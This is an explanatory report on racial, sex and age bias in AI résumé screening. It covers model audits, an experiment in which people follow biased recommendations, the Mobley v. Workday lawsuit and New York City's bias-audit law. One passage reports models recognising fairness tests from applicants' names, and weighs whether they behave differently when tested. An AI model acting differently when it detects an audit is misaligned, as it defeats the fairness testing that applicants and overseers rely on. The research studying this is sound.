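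Leaving out names might not help either. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a university's alumni network, some models favoured alumni of the historically Black Howard and Morehouse over those of Georgetown and Emory. Changing the model's internal numbers worked better. They gave the model texts that differed only in race or sex, and compared the average numbers for each group to find a direction along which the groups differed. They then moved each new résumé to the midpoint along that direction. If one group averaged 2 and the other 6, every résumé would get a 4 there and keep its other numbers. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points, usually with little loss of the model's general ability. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model does not normally have.

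Kitahara and Yamaguchi kept the candidates the same and varied the job advert. They gave six small models an explicit label for the candidate's race or sex and asked them to score how well the job suited that person from 1 to 10. Women scored 7.53 for adverts with words such as "collaborative" and 6.72 for adverts with words such as "competitive", while men's scores fell only from 7.11 to 6.85. Women therefore went from 0.42 points ahead of men to 0.13 behind, so most of what Kitahara and Yamaguchi treat as a penalty for women was the loss of a lead. Their main tests also examine each sex's drop separately, which does not establish that the two drops differ.

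The results for race are similar. When adverts stressed "cultural fit" instead of equal opportunity, Black candidates' scores fell from 8.45 to 6.25 and white candidates' from 7.16 to 6.16. White candidates scored lowest under both wordings.

In November 2026, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues reported in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that five language models estimated higher salaries for men than for women. They produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model estimated salaries twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or about $800 to $2,300 a year on a salary of $80,000.

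These versions differed in wording as well as name. Men's résumés had words such as "decisive" where women's had words such as "empathetic". To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and paired the male name, title and pronouns with the female wording, and vice versa. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of four models and two roles. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models playing the ordinary recruiter, and in one of the four playing the senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

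### Why the audits disagree

GPT-4o-mini gave women more interviews than men in Gao and colleagues' test, but lower salaries in Keita and colleagues'. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found the same split in older models within a single study. Across the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, but most models offered them less money, so an audit of hiring decisions alone would have found only a bias against men.

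The form of the answer also affects which applicants a model favours. An earlier audit of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage. Five recent models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave it a yes or no, and ranked applications in groups of four.

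Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. They had planned 36 comparisons, and about two would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, none was significant. In hiring, ratings favoured Black names by 0.047 points, about half the gap in the aid study. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, or about one of the 600 decisions each group received.

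Such a small gap suggests that names almost never changed a yes or no in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, whereas they changed it in 2% to 15% of pairs in Gao and colleagues' study. The choice of applications may explain much of this difference. A name that slightly raises or lowers a model's assessment changes the decision only if the applicant is close to the threshold. Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve base applications for hiring, and if few were borderline, few decisions could change. Gao and colleagues combined invented applicants with thousands of job adverts and probably had many more borderline cases. An instruction to accept only the top 10% raises the threshold, which may partly explain why it brought back the gaps that Karvonen and Marks had seen disappear.

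*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) shows that a model's shortlisting decisions can stay the same even when its scores change substantially. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, a model called MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100 but still shortlisted the résumé every time. A test that looks only at shortlisting decisions could therefore easily miss a small effect of an applicant's name.

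In side-by-side comparisons, the order of the applicants affects the result. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four. This effect was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, though they could not rule out that the two were equal. In Roy and colleagues' comparisons of two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. If an audit always listed the white applicant first, these order effects would look like racial bias.

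Kitahara and Yamaguchi's explicit labels may also be a source of disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran cite evidence that models respond more favourably to a direct statement of someone's race than to indirect signs of it, such as dialect. A label also makes clear what the researcher is varying.

Models can sometimes recognise a test from the applicants' names alone. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the request contained four identical applications under names suggesting four races, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, without being prompted towards that answer. They also ranked all four applicants equally every time, but they did so just as reliably when the applications differed only in a hobby. A tie is also the sensible answer when applications are identical and ties are allowed,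 so the equal ranks are weak evidence that the models changed their behaviour because they recognised a test.

Vohra and Ravikiran had to disguise the test to get informative rankings. They put four applications of different quality side by side and rotated the names, so that over many requests each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. Only 2% of the models' own descriptions then mentioned fairness or bias. But when the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose fairness for 70% of the disguised tests. The list seems to have suggested that answer, since the models also chose it for 74% of similar requests in which race did not vary.

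Even these careful auditors nearly reported a bias that did not exist. When they reworded the instructions, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white names, because the auditors had mistakenly assigned Black names to weaker applications on average. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

The best-supported conclusion from these audits is that recent models, when they judge one applicant at a time, seldom favour white names and sometimes favour Black ones, and that the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the setting. None of the audits establishes how language models in general treat applicants.

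### When a person makes the final choice

Most employers that use such tools still have a person review the results. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation. The study analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online, who had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with equally good résumés. The fifth was unqualified. Participants chose once without help, then three more times with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. In fact, the researchers had set how often the recommendations favoured each race, basing the moderate levels of bias on the behaviour of the embedding models from 2024.

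Because they had to choose three people, participants who avoided the unqualified candidate ended up with either a white or a non-white majority. These are the estimates for the eight better-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | Share that favoured white candidates | Participants who chose a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
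| Entirely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately pro-minority | 26% | 25% |
| Entirely pro-minority | 0% | 9% |

The participants followed moderate bias almost exactly and extreme bias about 90% of the time, whichever group it favoured. Even some who called the recommendations poor or unimportant moved towards them. Wilson and colleagues also had half the participants take a test of their unconscious associations before choosing. This seemed to make them choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

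The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) stresses that people showed no racial preference when they worked without AI or with balanced recommendations. For the lower-paid jobs, though, the shares choosing a white majority in those two conditions were 41% and 54%. The study could not detect even that 13-point difference, so it could easily have missed a modest preference.

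The experiment also made the recommendations easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were equally good and the participant had to drop one, so agreeing with the system never meant choosing a weaker candidate. A recruiter who knows the job might resist when the system prefers someone clearly worse, but the experiment did not test that. Still, real shortlists often contain several people of similar merit, and in those cases a human reviewer seems to offer little protection.

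### What changing the name leaves out

A name test changes only the name on a résumé, so it cannot detect bias based on other details. Suppose a system rejects everyone with a career gap and accepts everyone else, and 10% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have a gap. Swapping the names would never change a decision, so the system would pass the test while accepting 90% of men and 70% of women. Amazon's ranker could also have passed, because it marked down résumés that included the word "women's" or the names of two women's colleges, and these details would have been the same on both résumés in a pair.

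Name tests check for disparate treatment, whereas a disparate-impact claim starts from the selection rates of actual applicants. New York City requires auditors of hiring tools to compare these rates. Name tests also provide little evidence of discrimination by age or disability, although older workers are among those suing Workday, which makes screening software.

The test also doesn't show whether the system chooses well. For example, a program that rejected everyone would have no discordant pairs. In Roy and colleagues' study, one model detected missing qualifications only 26% of the time, even when prompted to check for them one by one.

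Equal average scores across groups of names may not protect individual applicants either. Roy and colleagues also compared Indian surnames associated with historically disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no overall difference. Yet one model gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. An employer with a cutoff of 60 would have rejected Nadar and interviewed Duraisamy. The researchers picked this example afterwards from a great many scores, so it is weak evidence of how common such differences are.

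A language model is only one part of a hiring system. An employer may add its own instructions, use other software to choose which résumés the model sees, or have recruiters reorder the results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates from a real recruitment platform, including some that recruiters compiled by hand, some from automated matching and some that combined the two. The recruiters' lists treated men and women more fairly than the fully automated ones, and more deliberation by recruiters made the results fairer still. The recruiters who searched by hand had no recommendations to copy, so this finding need not contradict the experiment in which people copied biased ones.

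## Mobley v. Workday: suing the maker of screening software

Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to handle job applications, in 2023, alleging discrimination. An applicant like him sees only his own rejections and usually cannot tell whether a program played any part in them, whereas researchers who audit a hiring system write the applications themselves and see every answer. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, describes the case as the first proposed class action to broadly challenge AI screening software. The federal court in San Francisco has ruled on whether applicants can sue a software maker and under which laws, but no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

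### A hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and was rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at Unum, an insurer, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Many of the employers also required personality tests, and he alleged that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on them.

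Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He sued Workday three months later.

A hundred rejections are hard to interpret. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to testimony from a Workday witness that the plaintiffs cite in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance each time would have about a 1-in-2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. But someone with a 2% chance each time, perhaps because the jobs were popular, would have a 13% chance of getting none. With so many people applying, many could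 have Mobley's record without any bias.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

The federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it did not allege enough facts to show that those laws covered Workday. Mobley amended it with more facts, and on 12 July 2024 she allowed the main claims to proceed.

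Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since such agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the job adverts himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. Other federal courts had held that a company can become an agent when an employer hands over one of its traditional functions, such as hiring. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed over the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. If so, Workday was liable in the same way as an employer.

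This does not make every software company an agent. Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then rejects everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer chose the rule and the program carried it out. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, helped choose which applicants to reject.

At a hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the design. Without liability for agents, then, it seemed that nobody would be responsible for deliberate discrimination. Barocas and Selbst had also raised the problem that employers often cannot repair software they have bought. The ruling partly solves this by making the company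 that can repair it a possible defendant.

Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed. He had argued that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, but under the court's precedents knowledge is not enough to establish intent. His disparate-impact claims survived. Lin compared his record to 100 qualified applicants with his traits all failing to get jobs at one employer. The comparison is generous to Mobley, because 100 people would have different weaknesses, while any weakness in his résumé could have affected all his applications. But he needed only a plausible claim at this stage, when a judge assumes the facts alleged are true.

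### From one applicant to 15,000

Four other applicants over 40 joined Mobley, and on 16 May 2025 Lin allowed them to invite others to join the age claim. Each person must opt in to a collective action of this kind. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applied a lenient standard that required substantial allegations, with some support, that a common policy had affected all the plaintiffs. Workday could challenge the collective again once both sides had gathered evidence.

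The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition of this phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, and the result must not have been a recommendation to hire. In addition, either the employer must have received the result or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, so a notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

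In July 2025 the judge expanded the case to include people scored or screened by features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired. People Matters reported that Workday had argued HiredScore was a "separate product" on separate technology. More than 15,000 people eventually joined the case.

Workday also argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act did not protect job applicants from disparate impact. The act forbids an employer to classify "his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that applicants cannot bring such claims. The AARP Foundation, part of a large organisation for older Americans, replied that an applicant is plainly an individual, and that *Griggs* had interpreted identical words in Title VII to protect applicants, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate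 Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026).

On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled for the applicants, HR Dive (2026) reported. A 2017 decision by the same district court had reached the same conclusion, but Workday argued that it relied on deference to the EEOC, which the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling of 2024 no longer allowed. Lin found that the earlier decision had not depended on deference, and that she could still treat the EEOC's long-standing view as persuasive. Workday asked to appeal immediately, according to Chang (2026), but Lin refused in July. The appeals court could therefore still overturn her ruling at the end of the case, after years of litigation over the age claim.

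In the same March ruling, Lin dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, because the plaintiffs had not explained how the software would disadvantage someone with a physical disability. They amended the complaint to allege that the software used proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment and medical leave. On 22 June Lin allowed the revised claim to proceed. She also held that Workday could be liable under California law to applicants in other states, because it had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

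### Three features

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to dissolve the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both of Workday's filings, which concern three features:

- Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job advert and from the application, compares them, and gives the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".
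- Spotlight measures how well an application fits the employer's requirements for the job.
- Fetch finds people who applied for earlier jobs and suggests them to recruiters for new ones.

Bias in the first two would lower some applicants' grades. People passed over by Fetch would find bias harder to notice, since they have not applied for the new job and receive no rejection.

Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer wants, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but a disparate impact claim does not require the software to have information about anyone's age. Suppose a skills matcher does not match an older name for a programming tool with the newer name in the advert. Older applicants might use the older name more often and get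 lower grades for the same skill.

The plaintiffs allege a different mechanism. They say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases. Workday denies this. Earlier in the case, the plaintiffs made a similar allegation about the Workday Assessment Connector, which Workday described as a bridge to other companies' tools. The Connector is not among the three features now in dispute.

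### Whether there is one common practice

A class action needs questions that the court can answer for everyone at once. The plaintiffs say they were all subject to the same practice, Workday's recommendation system. Lin provisionally accepted this in 2025, reasoning that a single policy can have an overall effect even if the effect varies between employers.

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Workday now says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. This seems to be one of its stronger arguments, because if Skills Match gave older applicants lower grades and Spotlight did not, an average across the two would not accurately describe either. The plaintiffs could respond by proposing a separate class for each feature, but each class would need its own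 evidence of a gap between older and younger applicants.

### Who was scored, and who decided

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. In their statements to the court, the plaintiffs described applying to 112 employers that had enabled one of its AI features and nearly 500 that had not, so most of the employers they named could not have used these features on them. But Workday told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up an applicant's Skills Match grade, so some of the missing evidence may be in its own systems.

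Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weak evidence that the software does not discriminate, because most applications fail anyway. A more useful test would be whether older applicants do worse relative to younger ones at employers that use a feature than at those that do not.

The two sides also disagree about who rejects applicants. The plaintiffs point to rejections that arrived within an hour or in the middle of the night, and to Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates. Workday says that its customers' recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, and that a court would therefore have to examine each job separately to determine whether Workday acted as the employer's agent.

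A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that a computer was involved, but the computer might have been applying an employer's simple rule, such as a licence requirement. The software would then be like Lin's spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable. However, a recommendation can do harm even if a human makes the final decision. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly. Lin's 2025 order likewise treated taking part in a decision as broader than making it automatically.

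### Proving an age gap without ages

To show that a feature disadvantages older applicants, the plaintiffs need to compare its results for people over and under 40. The data they have obtained from Workday contain no ages. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, and also declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused any disparity.

Asking the collective's 15,000 members for their ages would not solve the problem. They joined because they were over 40 and had failed to get a recommendation, so their answers could not be used to calculate how often older applicants succeed or to compare them with younger applicants.

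In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation year or length of work experience as a proxy for age, but only to identify people who should receive a notice. An expert could use the same proxies to estimate a gap, but putting people in the wrong age group would make the gap look smaller. Suppose a feature recommends 50% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones, and a fifth of the people in each estimated age group belong in the other. The estimated rates would be 48% and 42%, so a ten-point gap would look like six points. Some applicants leave dates off their résumés, as Workday says the plaintiffs sometimes did. If these applicants get different grades from other people their age, the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

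Even a reliable gap would not settle the case. An employer can defend itself under the age law by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity under Title VII. Lin held that people can seek an order to stop a discriminatory practice without showing that they would have got a job, because the harm is having to compete on unequal terms, but their qualifications may still matter if they want damages.

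Proof was much easier in the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, which hired people to teach English online. The agency said the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States because of their age. One applicant discovered this by resubmitting the same application with a later date of birth and getting an interview. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. The case alleged disparate treatment by one employer using an explicit rule, which a pair of applications could reveal. The same test would not reveal discrimination by a skills matcher that never receives a date of birth.

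### The federal government changes course

The EEOC had dismissed Mobley's complaint, but in 2024 it filed a brief supporting him, which argued that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent of its customers, according to Workforce Bulletin. Lin accepted the second argument. The EEOC later deleted the guidance on AI and disparate impact that it had cited, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted.

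On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone, the Associated Press reported.

The order's main objection to impact liability, much like the Federal Trade Commission's, is that it pushes employers into racial balancing to avoid lawsuits. New Haven, Connecticut, did something similar when it discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and it feared an impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted. An employer may take race into account in this way only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose an impact case. The danger is real,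 but the courts had already limited what employers may do to avoid such lawsuits.

Civil rights groups answer that an employer can often reduce a gap without considering anyone's race when it makes a decision. In *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of these groups, points out that several models can usually predict an outcome equally well while affecting groups differently. A developer that might face an impact claim has a reason to look for the fairest of them. This is a good answer when a fairer model is just as accurate. When every fairer model is noticeably less accurate, the employer has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and it again faces the pressure that worries the administration.

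The Leadership Conference also argues that impact suits let plaintiffs obtain internal records, which may reveal intentional discrimination they could not have known about. In Mobley's case, Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. But on 1 June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

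### Why the suit continues

The executive order leaves applicants' right to sue intact, and it does not bind judges. The EEOC had never sued over an employer's use of artificial intelligence, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), so its withdrawal did not remove a party from Mobley's case. The law firm evidently does not count iTutorGroup's fixed age limits as AI. Lin still relied partly on the agency's older interpretation of the age law in her ruling of March 2026, almost a year after the order.

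But private plaintiffs have to find lawyers who can handle a case of this size. In January 2026, a week before their request for a class action was due, Mobley's lawyers asked for six more months. They said they had been forced to postpone "virtually all depositions" because Workday's records were late and incomplete. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) responded that the lawyers' conduct raised serious questions about whether they could adequately represent the other applicants, which a court must be satisfied they can do before it certifies a class.

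Lin will hear the arguments about the class and the age collective on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins both, the named plaintiffs could continue their own claims, but the thousands of others would have to sue separately.

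## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

Mobley's lawyers could not obtain Workday's bias tests, but New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and to post the results online. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

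### What the law covers and requires

The law applies to software that uses techniques such as machine learning to score, rank or classify job applicants and candidates for promotion. The job must be attached to an office in the city. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

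Two employers could buy the same tool and only one be covered by the law. If the first gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a written test 30%, the law applies. If the second gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each, the law does not apply. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also excludes software that looks for people who have not applied for the job, so Workday's Fetch, which suggests earlier applicants for new openings, would probably fall outside the law.

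An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one.

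Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job advert. An employer that commits one violation a day can owe at most $547,500 a year.

The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It leaves out age and disability, so it would not have tested the age claim in Mobley's case. It also does not measure whether the tool chooses good candidates, and a tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.

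### Two ways to calculate the ratio

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The impact ratio for women is 47.0 / 48.0, or 0.98. Unlike a name test, this calculation can detect a tool that penalises career gaps.

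Many tools give a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. In DCWP's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". 54.3% of the 92 men and 44.7% of the 76 women score above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.82.

The median is a poor guide if the employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

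### The four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool that produces a low one, though other discrimination laws still apply. In practice people compare the ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests a disparate impact that deserves investigation. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

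An employer whose tool has a ratio below 0.8 has not necessarily broken the law, since the employer may be able to show that the tool is necessary for the job. An employer may also still be liable when the ratio is above 0.8. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and 800 more women would have been selected at the men's rate. A tool that rejects 2% of men and 10% of women has a ratio of 0.92, although it rejects women at five times the rate of men. If an employer uses three tools in succession, each with a ratio of 0.85 for women, every audit will show a ratio above 0.8, but women will get through all three at only 61% of the men's rate.

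The rule's federal basis is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied, particularly by the EEOC in the Guidelines. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, rescinding the agency's part of the Guidelines. New York's audits do not depend on the outcome, because the city wrote the formula into its own rule.

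### A tool that passes twice and fails once

The combined categories matter because a tool can clear 0.8 by sex and by race while treating one subgroup much worse. Here is an invented example with 2,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 410 | 41% | 0.82 |
| White | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1.00 |
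| Black | 1,000 | 410 | 41% | 0.82 |
| White men | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 500 | 160 | 32% | 0.64 |

Only Black women are at a disadvantage. White women and Black men do as well as white men, so comparing applicants by sex alone or by race alone makes the gap look smaller. Local Law 144 requires the figures for combined sex and race in the last four rows, so its audit would show the gap.

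Splitting applicants into smaller groups also makes the ratios less reliable. In DCWP's first example, the tool selects seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their ratio is 0.79, the only one below 0.8. If the tool had selected one more of them, it would have been 0.90. The tool selects white men most often, and even if it gave these women the same chance, the ratio for a group of 17 would fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time.

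A tiny group can also distort every other group's ratio if it has the highest rate, because the other rates are divided by that rate. In the "culture fit" example, two groups share the highest rate, 75%: 16 Hispanic men and four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. White men have a rate of 35%, so their ratio is 0.47.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but an employer could also use it to leave out the only low ratio in DCWP's own example. The employer must still publish that group's numbers, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves.

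### Records from several employers

An employer may publish an audit based on pooled records from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employers do not have to be hiring for similar jobs. Pooling gives the auditor larger groups, but it can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose a small employer's tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.60. A larger employer's version selects 400 of 800 men and 400 of 800 women. Together they select 50% of men and 46% of women, and both employers can publish a ratio of 0.92.

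Pooling two employers' data can also create a gap between men and women that exists at neither employer. Suppose one employer selects 60% of both male and female applicants, and the other selects 20% of both. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the first, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 52% for men and 28% for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.54 because more women applied to the employer with the lower selection rate.

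Another weakness of the audits is that their ratios leave out applicants who do not state their sex or race. DCWP forbids auditors to infer the missing information, so they report only how many such applicants there were. In DCWP's first example there are 250, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for a company that sells auditing software, name data reliability among the areas in which the law needs attention.

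### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for audits and notices the way a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish an audit would be 100% if only those 14 employers with city jobs used a covered tool, and 7% if 200 did. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool carries too little weight in hiring decisions to be covered, or may be hiding a bad result. It may also have posted the audit where the students did not find it, or sent its notices by email, which the law allows. Wright and colleagues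 call this situation "null compliance".

Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Outsiders cannot check such claims, because coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool's score internally. Even the employer may misjudge that weight, since the people who make the final choice may follow the tool closely, as they did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

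The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But the reports omitted a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and small groups are the most likely to fall below 0.8 by chance. Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, since a low ratio could help someone sue them for far more than the city's fine. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

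### The State Comptroller's audit

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

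DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but few reached it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants would also have trouble complaining because they may not know that a tool assessed them or how much weight it carried.

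The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because misrouted calls could account for some of the shortage of complaints. The 32 companies reviewed also came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review could not find employers that had published none.

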